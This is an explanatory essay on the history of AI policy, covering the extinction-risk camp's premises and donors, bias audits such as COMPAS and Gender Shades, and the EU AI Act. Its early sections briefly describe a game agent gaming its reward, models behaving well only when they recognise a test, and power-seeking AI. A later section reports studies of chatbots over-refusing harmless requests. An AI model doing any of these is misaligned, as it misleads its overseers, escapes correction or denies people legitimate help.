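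**Nobody can yet specify a goal properly, or verify that a system has it.** In 2016 researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. The program circled a lagoon indefinitely, hitting the same targets and catching fire, and never finished the race. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, gives a commercial example from Russell in Palladium's 2019 interview *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*. Russell suggested that Facebook's software, told to maximise clicks, might learn to make people more radical because radicals click more. Campaigners against present harms would recognise that problem, but would be more likely to blame the company than the difficulty of specifying a goal.

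Chatbots have since weakened the half of the premise about specifying human values. A modern chatbot understands that a request for paperclips is not permission to kill people, although nobody wrote it a definition of human values. Tallinn had suggested a version of this solution in 2019, proposing AI that would work out for itself what people want. The other half, about the difficulty of verification, has held up better, because a system can understand an instruction without following it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that safety researchers have to show the absence of dangerous behaviour across a practically unlimited range of inputs, and that a model might behave well only because it has recognised a test.

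**A failure could be irreversible.** People can switch off or correct a machine that is weaker than they are, but they may get no second attempt with a stronger one. This premise depends heavily on speed. In a long 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress would come from many small improvements spread over many firms, so no single project could suddenly overpower the rest. More recently, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have compared AI to electricity, which took decades to spread. On either view, smaller failures would come first and people would learn from them. The camp answers that warnings help only if someone acts on them, and that companies in a race have reasons not to. Because this answer is more about politics than machines, someone can expect gradual progress and still be frightened.

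All four premises have to hold to some degree, so modest doubts about each add up. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities:

| Step, each assuming the steps above it | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building advanced, goal-directed AI becomes feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
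| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six together | about 5% |

He raised the total to more than 10% the following year. None of the six figures comes from measurement, and halving any of them halves the result. The table still helps locate disagreements. Someone who thinks safe AI will be easy to build would dispute the third figure, while Hanson objects to the fifth.

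### Counting future lives

Even a small chance of extinction can look like the world's most important problem if future generations count. In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom estimated how many lives were at stake. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10^16 people (ten thousand trillion) will live in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom concluded that even this reduction was worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people, and he called the figures conservative because they left out space colonies and minds that run on computers.

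Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) compares helping a billion people in extreme poverty with helping 0.00000000001% of the 10^23 people who might one day live in our part of the universe. The second group has ten billion people, so helping it would benefit ten times as many. Longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority, can therefore seem to imply that donors should neglect the poor.

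One reason critics reject such calculations is that nobody can tell a project that lowers the risk by one in 100 million from a project that does nothing, or from one that raises it by the same amount. The result then depends on a probability that someone has made up. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote about this problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can always promise more, until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

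In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the sum on its own terms, arguing that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, partly because they neglect later dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century and never becomes safer. It can then expect about ten more centuries, which at Bostrom's rate means 10 billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by one in 100 million is now worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. To restore the larger number, one has to believe that the present is unusually dangerous and that very safe ages will follow. Many longtermists believe this, some because they expect a well-behaved superintelligence to protect everyone, but it is another premise to defend.

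Other critics deny that we owe anything to people who may never exist. The case for worrying about AI can survive that objection by counting only people alive today. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll among the current 8 billion would be 400 million. The case then depends on whether 5% is a sensible estimate, which is again a dispute about the four premises.

### The donors

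The calculation mattered because effective altruists were trying to direct charity by calculation. Their movement began around 2009 with two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. As Crary recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the two first concentrated on global poverty and the treatment of farm animals, and groups in the movement eventually directed more than $400 million a year. Over the 2010s the movement's leading thinkers gave more weight to future people, and by about 2019 they ranked AI as the most pressing existential threat.

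Tallinn got involved earlier, after reading Yudkowsky's essays around 2009. He began donating to Yudkowsky's institute and helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He also put much of his effort into talking to people. By 2019 he was speaking regularly with the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he told Palladium magazine that they were competent. He thought OpenAI was much better placed than DeepMind because its founders had been concerned about safety from the start. By 2021, seven of OpenAI's senior staff had left to found Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety.

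Karnofsky, who later led the camp's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, started as a sceptic. His objection about tools came from a long critique of the Singularity Institute, in which he advised against giving it money. Over the next few years he changed his mind about the danger. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed about $1.2 million to a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official focus in 2016, when it gave about $5.6 million to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and only $500,000 to MIRI, whose technical work it still doubted.

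Justen puts the foundation's total for the cause since 2016 at more than $530 million. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, puts the figure since January 2024 alone at over $205 million. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main backer. Transformer discloses this, as Justen discloses his own tie, but well-informed accounts of this network by people it does not pay are hard to find.

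### Researchers before the public

These donors and institutes gathered in California and Oxford. California had AI companies, programmers who read LessWrong, and newly rich people who could fund unusual causes. Oxford had philosophers trained to take a strange argument seriously if they could not find a mistake in it, and it was an hour from DeepMind's offices in London. Brussels had little to offer the camp before 2016. No leading AGI laboratory had its headquarters there. Organisations gain influence there by commenting on draft legislation, but the Commission did not propose its AI law until 2021, and the camp's thesis was about machines that did not exist yet.

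The extinction-risk camp saw the danger as an unsolved technical problem, so it focused on persuading the researchers who might solve it. In 2014 most of them were not interested. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that academics had long dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Frightening newspaper stories would have made academics more suspicious.

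Researchers also had power that ordinary voters lacked. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by people who work in AI and attributed their successes to a shared culture and to employers' competition for a small number of specialists. Belfield worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. His explanation implies that researchers would have less influence if they became easier to replace.

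In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought academics, company researchers and people like Bostrom together in Puerto Rico and kept journalists out. The participants produced an open letter, with a list of research questions, that called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems must do what we want. It did not ask anyone to stop or slow down, and it was not about extinction. It was mild enough for almost everyone to sign, including DeepMind's founders and Yann LeCun, who then headed AI research at Facebook and later became one of the camp's firmest opponents. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

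The conference did much to make the subject respectable. By mid-2016 researchers at Google and OpenAI had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which discussed a cleaning robot that knocks over vases and left superintelligence largely aside. But the conference did nothing to restrain the companies. In December 2015 Musk and Sam Altman had founded OpenAI, partly so that DeepMind would not control AGI alone, and the camp now had sympathisers at two competing laboratories. By the time of his Palladium interview, Tallinn was already thinking about firmer measures. He suggested that governments prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power, because satellites can spot data centres but not algorithms, though he did not yet recommend such regulation. The camp did not take its demands to the public on a large scale until the letters of 2023.

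### How the community checks its claims

AI safety grew up outside the universities and needed its own ways of deciding what was true. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four of them: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", which recruits people and produces knowledge through the same channels. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and then use research from its forums at work. Members took their assumptions with them into companies, universities and policy organisations.

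Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the weakness of this system is that people post research no outside reviewer has checked, and others quickly build on it because everyone feels the matter is urgent. Her team began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums, so it studied a richer and larger community than the one that met in Puerto Rico. The team's own paper also had sympathetic readers, as it appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday whose contributors reviewed each other's work, one of its editors told Hendrix.

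People in the field give practical reasons for avoiding journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Other AI researchers also post papers before review, but in the safety community colleagues, funders and friends are more often the same people, many of them in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. This overlap can let a shared mistake survive for a long time.

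Attempts to measure the problem have been small so far. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. He coded the papers alone and did not compare them with ordinary AI papers, which might have done no better. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary map of who wrote with whom on 200 papers, places universities at the centre of the network and the big laboratories nearer the edge, which fits poorly with the image of a field based on online forums. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) questioned 17 experts and found more disagreement with the standard extinction argument than he had expected.

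The clearest gap is between this community and the people who study AI's present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own field, with only fragile links to the other. Each group therefore misses criticism from the people most likely to question its assumptions.

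## The campaign against biased and abusive output, 2014–2021

While the extinction-risk camp sought support from AI researchers, other academics and journalists began testing software that courts, employers and police forces already used. The present-harms camp drew its evidence from these audits, which later brought it into conflict with the companies that employed some of its leading members.

In December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal during NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They cited growing anxiety about automated decisions in hiring, healthcare and policing in the programme entry, NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had left an industry job in 2011 to study such questions, when as far as she knew nobody else was thinking about them. She wrote in her report on the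 workshop, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that she was delighted it had taken place at all.

By 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference at New York University's law school, and the organisers expected over 450 people. The MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook's research arm helped pay for it, according to a press release from the conference, which has been called ACM FAccT since 2020.

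Companies were meanwhile developing their own approach to AI ethics. In an essay excerpted by Public Seminar, Peter Asaro of The New School describes the ethics board that DeepMind's founders demanded when Google bought their company. The board reportedly included Nick Bostrom. Asaro also counts well over 100 sets of ethical principles, none of them binding, and calls the exercise "ethics washing", an attempt to avoid regulation. Companies had more difficulty turning audits to their advantage because audits compared their products with a measurable standard.

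### Scoring defendants

The most influential audit came from ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, in May 2016. Its reporters examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The maker, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions but told ProPublica that the exact calculation was proprietary, so the reporters compared the scores with later arrests. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request, kept only the people scored before trial, and searched for new arrests within two years. They had the full two years of records for 7,214 people, and counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

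| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the scores' errors. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the score meant much the same for everyone, since about six in ten people with a higher-risk score were arrested again, whatever their race.

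Both descriptions were accurate, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they had to conflict. Her argument rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who were arrested again, and PPV is the share of those scored as higher-risk in the group who were arrested again. FPR is the share of people not arrested again who had a higher-risk score, and FNR is the share of people arrested again who had a low-risk score. If two groups have the same PPV but a different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the predictions are perfect.

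If the Broward County scores were adjusted to give Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants (23% false positives and 48% false negatives), about 70% of Black defendants with a higher-risk score would have a new arrest, compared with 59% of white defendants with such a score. White defendants could fairly complain that the court was treating them as dangerous on weaker evidence.

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that unequal false-positive rates are a poor test of fairness. But someone who stays in jail because of a score, and who would not have reoffended, has reason to care about them. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates can produce unequal penalties, and she treats fairness as an ethical question that statistics cannot settle. The arrest data are also flawed because arrests depend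 on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

The audit also found that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so. That result is damaging under any definition of fairness. The campaign group Privacy International highlighted the figure in *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. In July 2018 more than 100 American civil-rights and community groups signed a statement against using tools like COMPAS to decide who stays in jail before trial.

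### Reading faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. In two existing test sets, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could fail badly on darker faces and still get a good overall result. They built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

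| Share of faces misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company that reported only its overall error rate would have hidden nearly all of this. Lower-quality photographs from some African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the pictures were good and the members' skin tones varied most. Every one of Microsoft's mistakes there involved a darker-skinned woman. Campaigners often cited the study in the debate over police use of facial recognition, but it did not test whether the software could identify a suspect, which is what police use it for.

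In a 2019 follow-up, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of them. Public embarrassment had evidently prompted only the named companies to improve. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial-recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily.

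### *Stochastic Parrots* and Gebru's exit from Google

By 2020 the camp was turning to large language models, the systems that later powered chatbots. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models could be too big. They thought the environmental harm would fall mostly on poor countries that gained little from models built for English. They also argued that a bigger collection of training text is not necessarily more representative, because young people and rich countries are over-represented on the internet and filtering narrows the range of voices further. A big collection may also be impossible to document properly, so they recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

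The title comes from their argument that a language model predicts strings of words without understanding them, while readers supply the meaning out of habit. A fluent model can therefore spread the prejudices in its training text and make them sound more authoritative than they should.

Some of these arguments have held up poorly. The environmental argument relied partly on an estimate that a single training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 50 times an average person's yearly emissions. Later in 2021, researchers at Google and Berkeley estimated that the real figure was about 88 times lower. The claim that language models succeed only at tasks solvable by manipulating the form of language would have led few readers to expect a model like Fable 5, whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed the American government in 2026. The warning about readers has held up better, because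 people can trust a fluent answer too much whether or not the system understands it.

Google's treatment of the paper made it famous. Gebru, who led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, said the paper had passed internal review before managers told her to retract it or remove her name. According to Vice, she offered to remove her name if Google met certain conditions, such as being open about how it had reviewed the paper. She said that otherwise she could "work on a last date", according to tweets quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. She also sent an angry email to an internal mailing list. On 2 December 2020 a more senior manager told her staff that Google had accepted her resignation.

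Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that Gebru had chosen to resign (The Next Web, 2020). Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her email and Dean's message to staff, in which he described her conditions as an ultimatum. He also complained that the draft ignored newer research on efficiency, and the later carbon estimate supports this point. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her over her email. Vice reported that her direct manager knew of no resignation.

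The two accounts agree on most of the events. Gebru offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and ended her employment at once. An offer to discuss a date is not a resignation in the ordinary sense, so "fired" is the better word. Google's motive is harder to establish, because she faced objections to the paper and anger about the email at almost the same time.

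A letter of support gathered more than 1,400 signatures within two days, nearly 600 of them from Google staff (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). In slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited three further collaborators who are not named on the published paper. The paper lists Mitchell only as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google dismissed her in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company, and the FAccT conference suspended Google's sponsorship soon afterwards. Many in the camp concluded that they could not do this work at a company that sold the product.

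### How a filter decides what is abusive

In this field, "toxicity" usually means a score from a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. To train one, a company pays raters to judge whether thousands of comments are abusive, and the program learns which patterns of words go with their answers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released the best-known example, Perspective, in 2017. Jigsaw asked raters whether a comment was rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion, and a score of 0.8 means roughly that eight readers in ten would say it was.

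Whoever uses the classifier chooses the threshold. A newspaper might send every comment that scores above 0.7 to a moderator and hide those above 0.95. Developers of language models use similar classifiers to remove text from training data, penalise abusive answers during training, or check an answer before the user sees it.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are abusive. A filter that catches 90% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest makes 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones. If the platform raised the threshold, the results would be like those in the second row.

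| Filter (all rates invented) | Abusive posts flagged | Abusive posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of abuse, flags 5% of the rest | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Catches 60% of abuse, flags 0.5% of the rest | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,950 | 55% |

The first filter classifies 95% of all posts correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly. The wrong flags outnumber the correct ones because harmless posts outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1. Raising the threshold cuts the wrong flags by nine-tenths but lets through four times as much abuse. Which filter is better depends on what happens to flagged posts. The 49,500 wrong flags take up staff time if human moderators review the posts, but silence people if the posts are deleted.

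The mistakes of abuse classifiers also follow patterns. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the abusive comments in their training data but only 0.5% of all comments, so a classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse. They reduced the problem by adding harmless sentences containing such words to the training data.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined tweet datasets commonly used to train hate speech classifiers. Raters had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and classifiers trained on their labels did the same. One classifier labelled nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with fewer than one in ten of those in white-aligned English. In a separate experiment, raters were less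 likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so part of the error came from raters having too little context.

If a tenth of the harmless posts in the invented example are in such a dialect, and the filter flags them at twice the rate of the rest, their writers receive 9,000 of the 49,500 wrong flags, or 18%. A filter that a platform bought partly to protect Black users would silence them disproportionately, which is why researchers who want less abuse online were among the first to criticize crude filters. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found a similar problem with a list of banned words that Google had used to clean a large collection of web text. The list removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and about 6% of those in white-aligned English.

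Newer systems make the same kinds of mistake. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with about five million queries. The services often treated a group's name alone, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They also flagged people who were arguing against hate speech and missed coded insults. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) tested 32 language models with 80,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. Companies have since replaced many of those models, but the same trade-off applies to any fixed system that cannot fully separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

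### The free-speech objection

Critics who call this work language policing object to its error rates, but they also argue that nobody can define "toxic" neutrally, so a filter imposes the opinions of a company's raters and policy staff on millions of people. Users may never know that a chatbot withheld an answer, because they see only the bland one it gave instead. A newspaper with a strict editor has competitors, but a few companies supply most of the world's chatbots.

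Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, tested this in 2024 with 140 requests on controversial subjects. The leading chatbots refused about 40% of them. None would write a post against letting transgender women compete in women's sport, though most would write one in favour. The test is better evidence than the usual embarrassing screenshot because it compares opposite sides of one question, but it was small and companies have since changed the models.

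The camp replies that leaving output alone is also a choice about who is harmed. Microsoft made something close to that choice in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to praise Hitler, and the company withdrew it within a day. On platforms, abuse drives its targets away, so an unfiltered discussion also loses participants. Amnesty International and the company Element AI estimated in 2018 that Black women in politics and journalism were 84% more likely than white women to receive abusive or problematic tweets.

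This reply refutes the idea that doing nothing is neutral, but it does not settle who should choose the threshold or how someone can appeal against a wrong flag. On those questions the two sides are closer than the label suggests. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of campaign groups, spent years opposing EU proposals that would have pushed platforms to filter uploads automatically, because it expected the filters to remove lawful speech. The American constitution restrains only government, so the legal dispute in the United States is about whether officials have pressured a company. European countries ban some hate speech outright, so companies there have a legal reason to filter. Both versions of the dispute later became much more partisan, over the EU's Digital Services Act and President Trump's order against "woke AI".

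### Organisations and donors on two continents

Most of the camp's American organisations date from these years. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League came first, in 2016. In 2017 Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University to study the social effects of AI. In December 2021, a year to the day after she left Google, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from donors that included the Ford and MacArthur foundations and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Older civil-rights groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), brought the campaign lawyers and members across the country.

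The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which had long funded civil-rights work, were among the main donors. In 2017 LinkedIn's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, and the foundation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, supplied most of the $27 million fund for AI ethics that helped pay for the 2018 conference. These sums were modest beside Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety, but the two fields produced similar numbers of conference papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* counts 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The comparison slightly overstates ethics' share, because two of the 12 conferences specialise in it and safety researchers often skip conferences altogether.

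Europe's organisations grew out of an older movement for privacy and digital rights. EDRi was founded in 2002, and Access Now, an international group with an office in Brussels, in 2009. AlgorithmWatch started in Berlin in the mid-2010s with a narrower focus on automated decisions. In Europe too, much of the money was American. Ford, Luminate (another Omidyar organisation) and Open Society joined German and other European foundations in 2020 to create the European AI Fund, which pays groups to work on AI policy.

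European campaigners could also complain to public bodies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. National data-protection authorities can investigate a company, order it to stop and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The United States has no equivalent federal authority, so American groups depended more on lawsuits and the press.

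Campaigners against Clearview AI went to court in the United States and to regulators in Europe. The company had copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police a tool for searching them, as the *New York Times* revealed in January 2020. The ACLU sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, and in 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the country. In Europe, Privacy International and its allies complained to regulators, and the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined the company €20 million the same year. The fines had little effect because Clearview, which had no European office, denied that the regulators had jurisdiction and refused to pay.

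Litigation worked better against public bodies. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to identify people likely to be committing benefit fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. That August the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a facial-recognition case supported by the campaign group Liberty, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

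Audits without legal backing were easier to dispute or stop. In 2018 the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80% and that police should set it at 95% or higher. The point was reasonable, but Amazon had chosen the default, and police forces were free to leave it unchanged. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch shut down a study of what Instagram promoted, for which about 1,500 volunteers had let it collect data from their feeds. Facebook, Instagram's owner, had objected that the project broke its terms of service, and AlgorithmWatch could not risk a lawsuit against a company of that size.

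## Brussels drafts a product-safety law and Washington writes principles, 2018–2022

An audit could embarrass a company, but only a law could require it to test its product before selling it. Between 2018 and 2022 the present-harms camp asked for such laws in Brussels and Washington. By the end of 2022 the EU had a bill on its way to becoming law, and the United States had a nonbinding white paper.

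### From guidelines to a bill

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write ethical guidelines for AI. Its members included Jaan Tallinn, from the extinction-risk camp, but few specialists in ethics. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped draft the group's "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including state scoring of citizens and systems that people could no longer understand or control. In April 2019 he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and he called the finished guidelines "ethics washing".

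The guidelines had more effect than he expected. After more than 350 organisations had tried out a checklist, the European Commission used the guidelines for the main technical requirements in its 2021 *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the bill that became the AI Act. The bill also banned some kinds of scoring of people by the state.

Before becoming Commission president in December 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. In February 2020 she published a White Paper for consultation instead. A leaked draft had included the option of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, but the published version only called for a debate. That October the European Parliament voted 559 to 44 to ask for a law, and attached a draft. Parliament could not introduce the bill itself,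 but von der Leyen had promised to answer such requests with legislation.

The White Paper drew 1,215 replies, including 352 from companies and business associations. Jonas Tallberg and colleagues later analysed replies to the EU's consultations on AI and found that every kind of organisation supported some regulation, but that businesses worried less about AI and wanted looser rules. The study did not trace whose preferences ended up in the text.

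The Commission's summary of the replies allows a rough comparison with the bill. Respondents mostly wanted a narrow definition of AI, but the bill's definition was broad enough to cover ordinary statistical methods. On enforcement, more than half of those who gave an opinion, especially business associations, wanted companies to assess themselves first and authorities to check afterwards. The Commission adopted that approach for most high-risk systems. This may not have been a victory for business, because the EU already let the makers of many toys and machines assess themselves and the Commission might have chosen the same approach anyway.

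The Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. It settled on binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. Its internal review board rejected the first assessment of the bill's likely effects and accepted a revised one in March 2021, a month before the Commission published the bill.

### Four levels of risk

The strictest level was a short list of banned uses. Nobody could sell or use AI that manipulated people subliminally, or exploited their age or disability, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Public authorities could not score people's trustworthiness if the score led to unjustified treatment. The police could not use live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims such as missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to trace people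 suspected of certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, though in an emergency the police could start before requesting approval.

High-risk uses were legal if the company followed a set procedure before sale. Some were safety components of products that already needed an outside inspection, such as lifts and medical devices. The others were on a list covering eight areas, including education, hiring, credit, policing and asylum. The Commission could add uses within those areas but not new areas.

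The third level carried only transparency duties. A chatbot's maker had to ensure people knew they were talking to a machine, and anyone who published a deepfake had to label it, with some exceptions. The draft added no duties for all other systems, such as spam filters.

These levels applied to uses, so the same face-matching software could be illegal in a police camera and almost unregulated in a phone.

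### A CV-screening tool goes through the procedure

Suppose a company has written a program that ranks job applications. The bill's list names the filtering of applications as a high-risk use, so the company has to take these steps before selling it:

1. It identifies the foreseeable risks, including the risks from misuse, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. It makes sure that its training data are relevant, representative, complete and free of errors, and examines them for bias. It may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, if it strictly needs to do so to detect bias.
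3. It designs the program to keep logs and to let a person override the ranking, and tests its accuracy and security.
4. It writes technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for employers, including how well the program performs on the groups of people it will rank.
5. It checks its own compliance without an outside inspector, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and kettles, and registers the program in a public database.

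After the sale, the employer has to follow the instructions, monitor the program, and suspend it if it becomes dangerous to health, safety or rights, while the company that sold the program has to keep collecting data on how it performs. JD Supra's *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* gives the maximum fine as €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That maximum applied to banned uses and faulty training data. The Commission estimated that a high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, a total of 5% to 9% of its value.

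Most of this is ordinary product-safety law. A toy maker also assesses hazards, usually follows European standards, compiles a file and signs a declaration. The duties were precautionary because they applied before anyone had shown that a particular program did harm. The Commission could also add a use to the list because of its potential for harm, and had to consider how easily people could reverse that harm. But the company judged for itself whether the risk was acceptable, and the bill set no numerical limit, so it required much less than the proof of safety that Stuart Russell wants.

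The bill sets no number, so if the program shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, it is unclear whether that gap is too large. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in use since 1978, American agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. Here the ratio is 67%, so an American employer might have to justify the program. The American test is clearer, but nobody is required to apply it before the program goes on sale.

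In their interview, Pethokoukis and Howell defend this reliance on remedies after harm occurs. Howell argues that product recalls, negligence claims and consumer law already exist, and that developers have their own reasons to avoid selling something harmful. These remedies work best when victims know what has hurt them. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that a program made the decision, and can't see how it treated other applicants.

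### What the campaigners wanted

European campaigners had organised before the bill appeared. In January 2021 EDRi and about 60 other groups asked the Commission to set red lines. The next month their allies started a petition to ban biometric mass surveillance, but it gathered fewer than 100,000 signatures and needed a million to oblige the Commission to respond.

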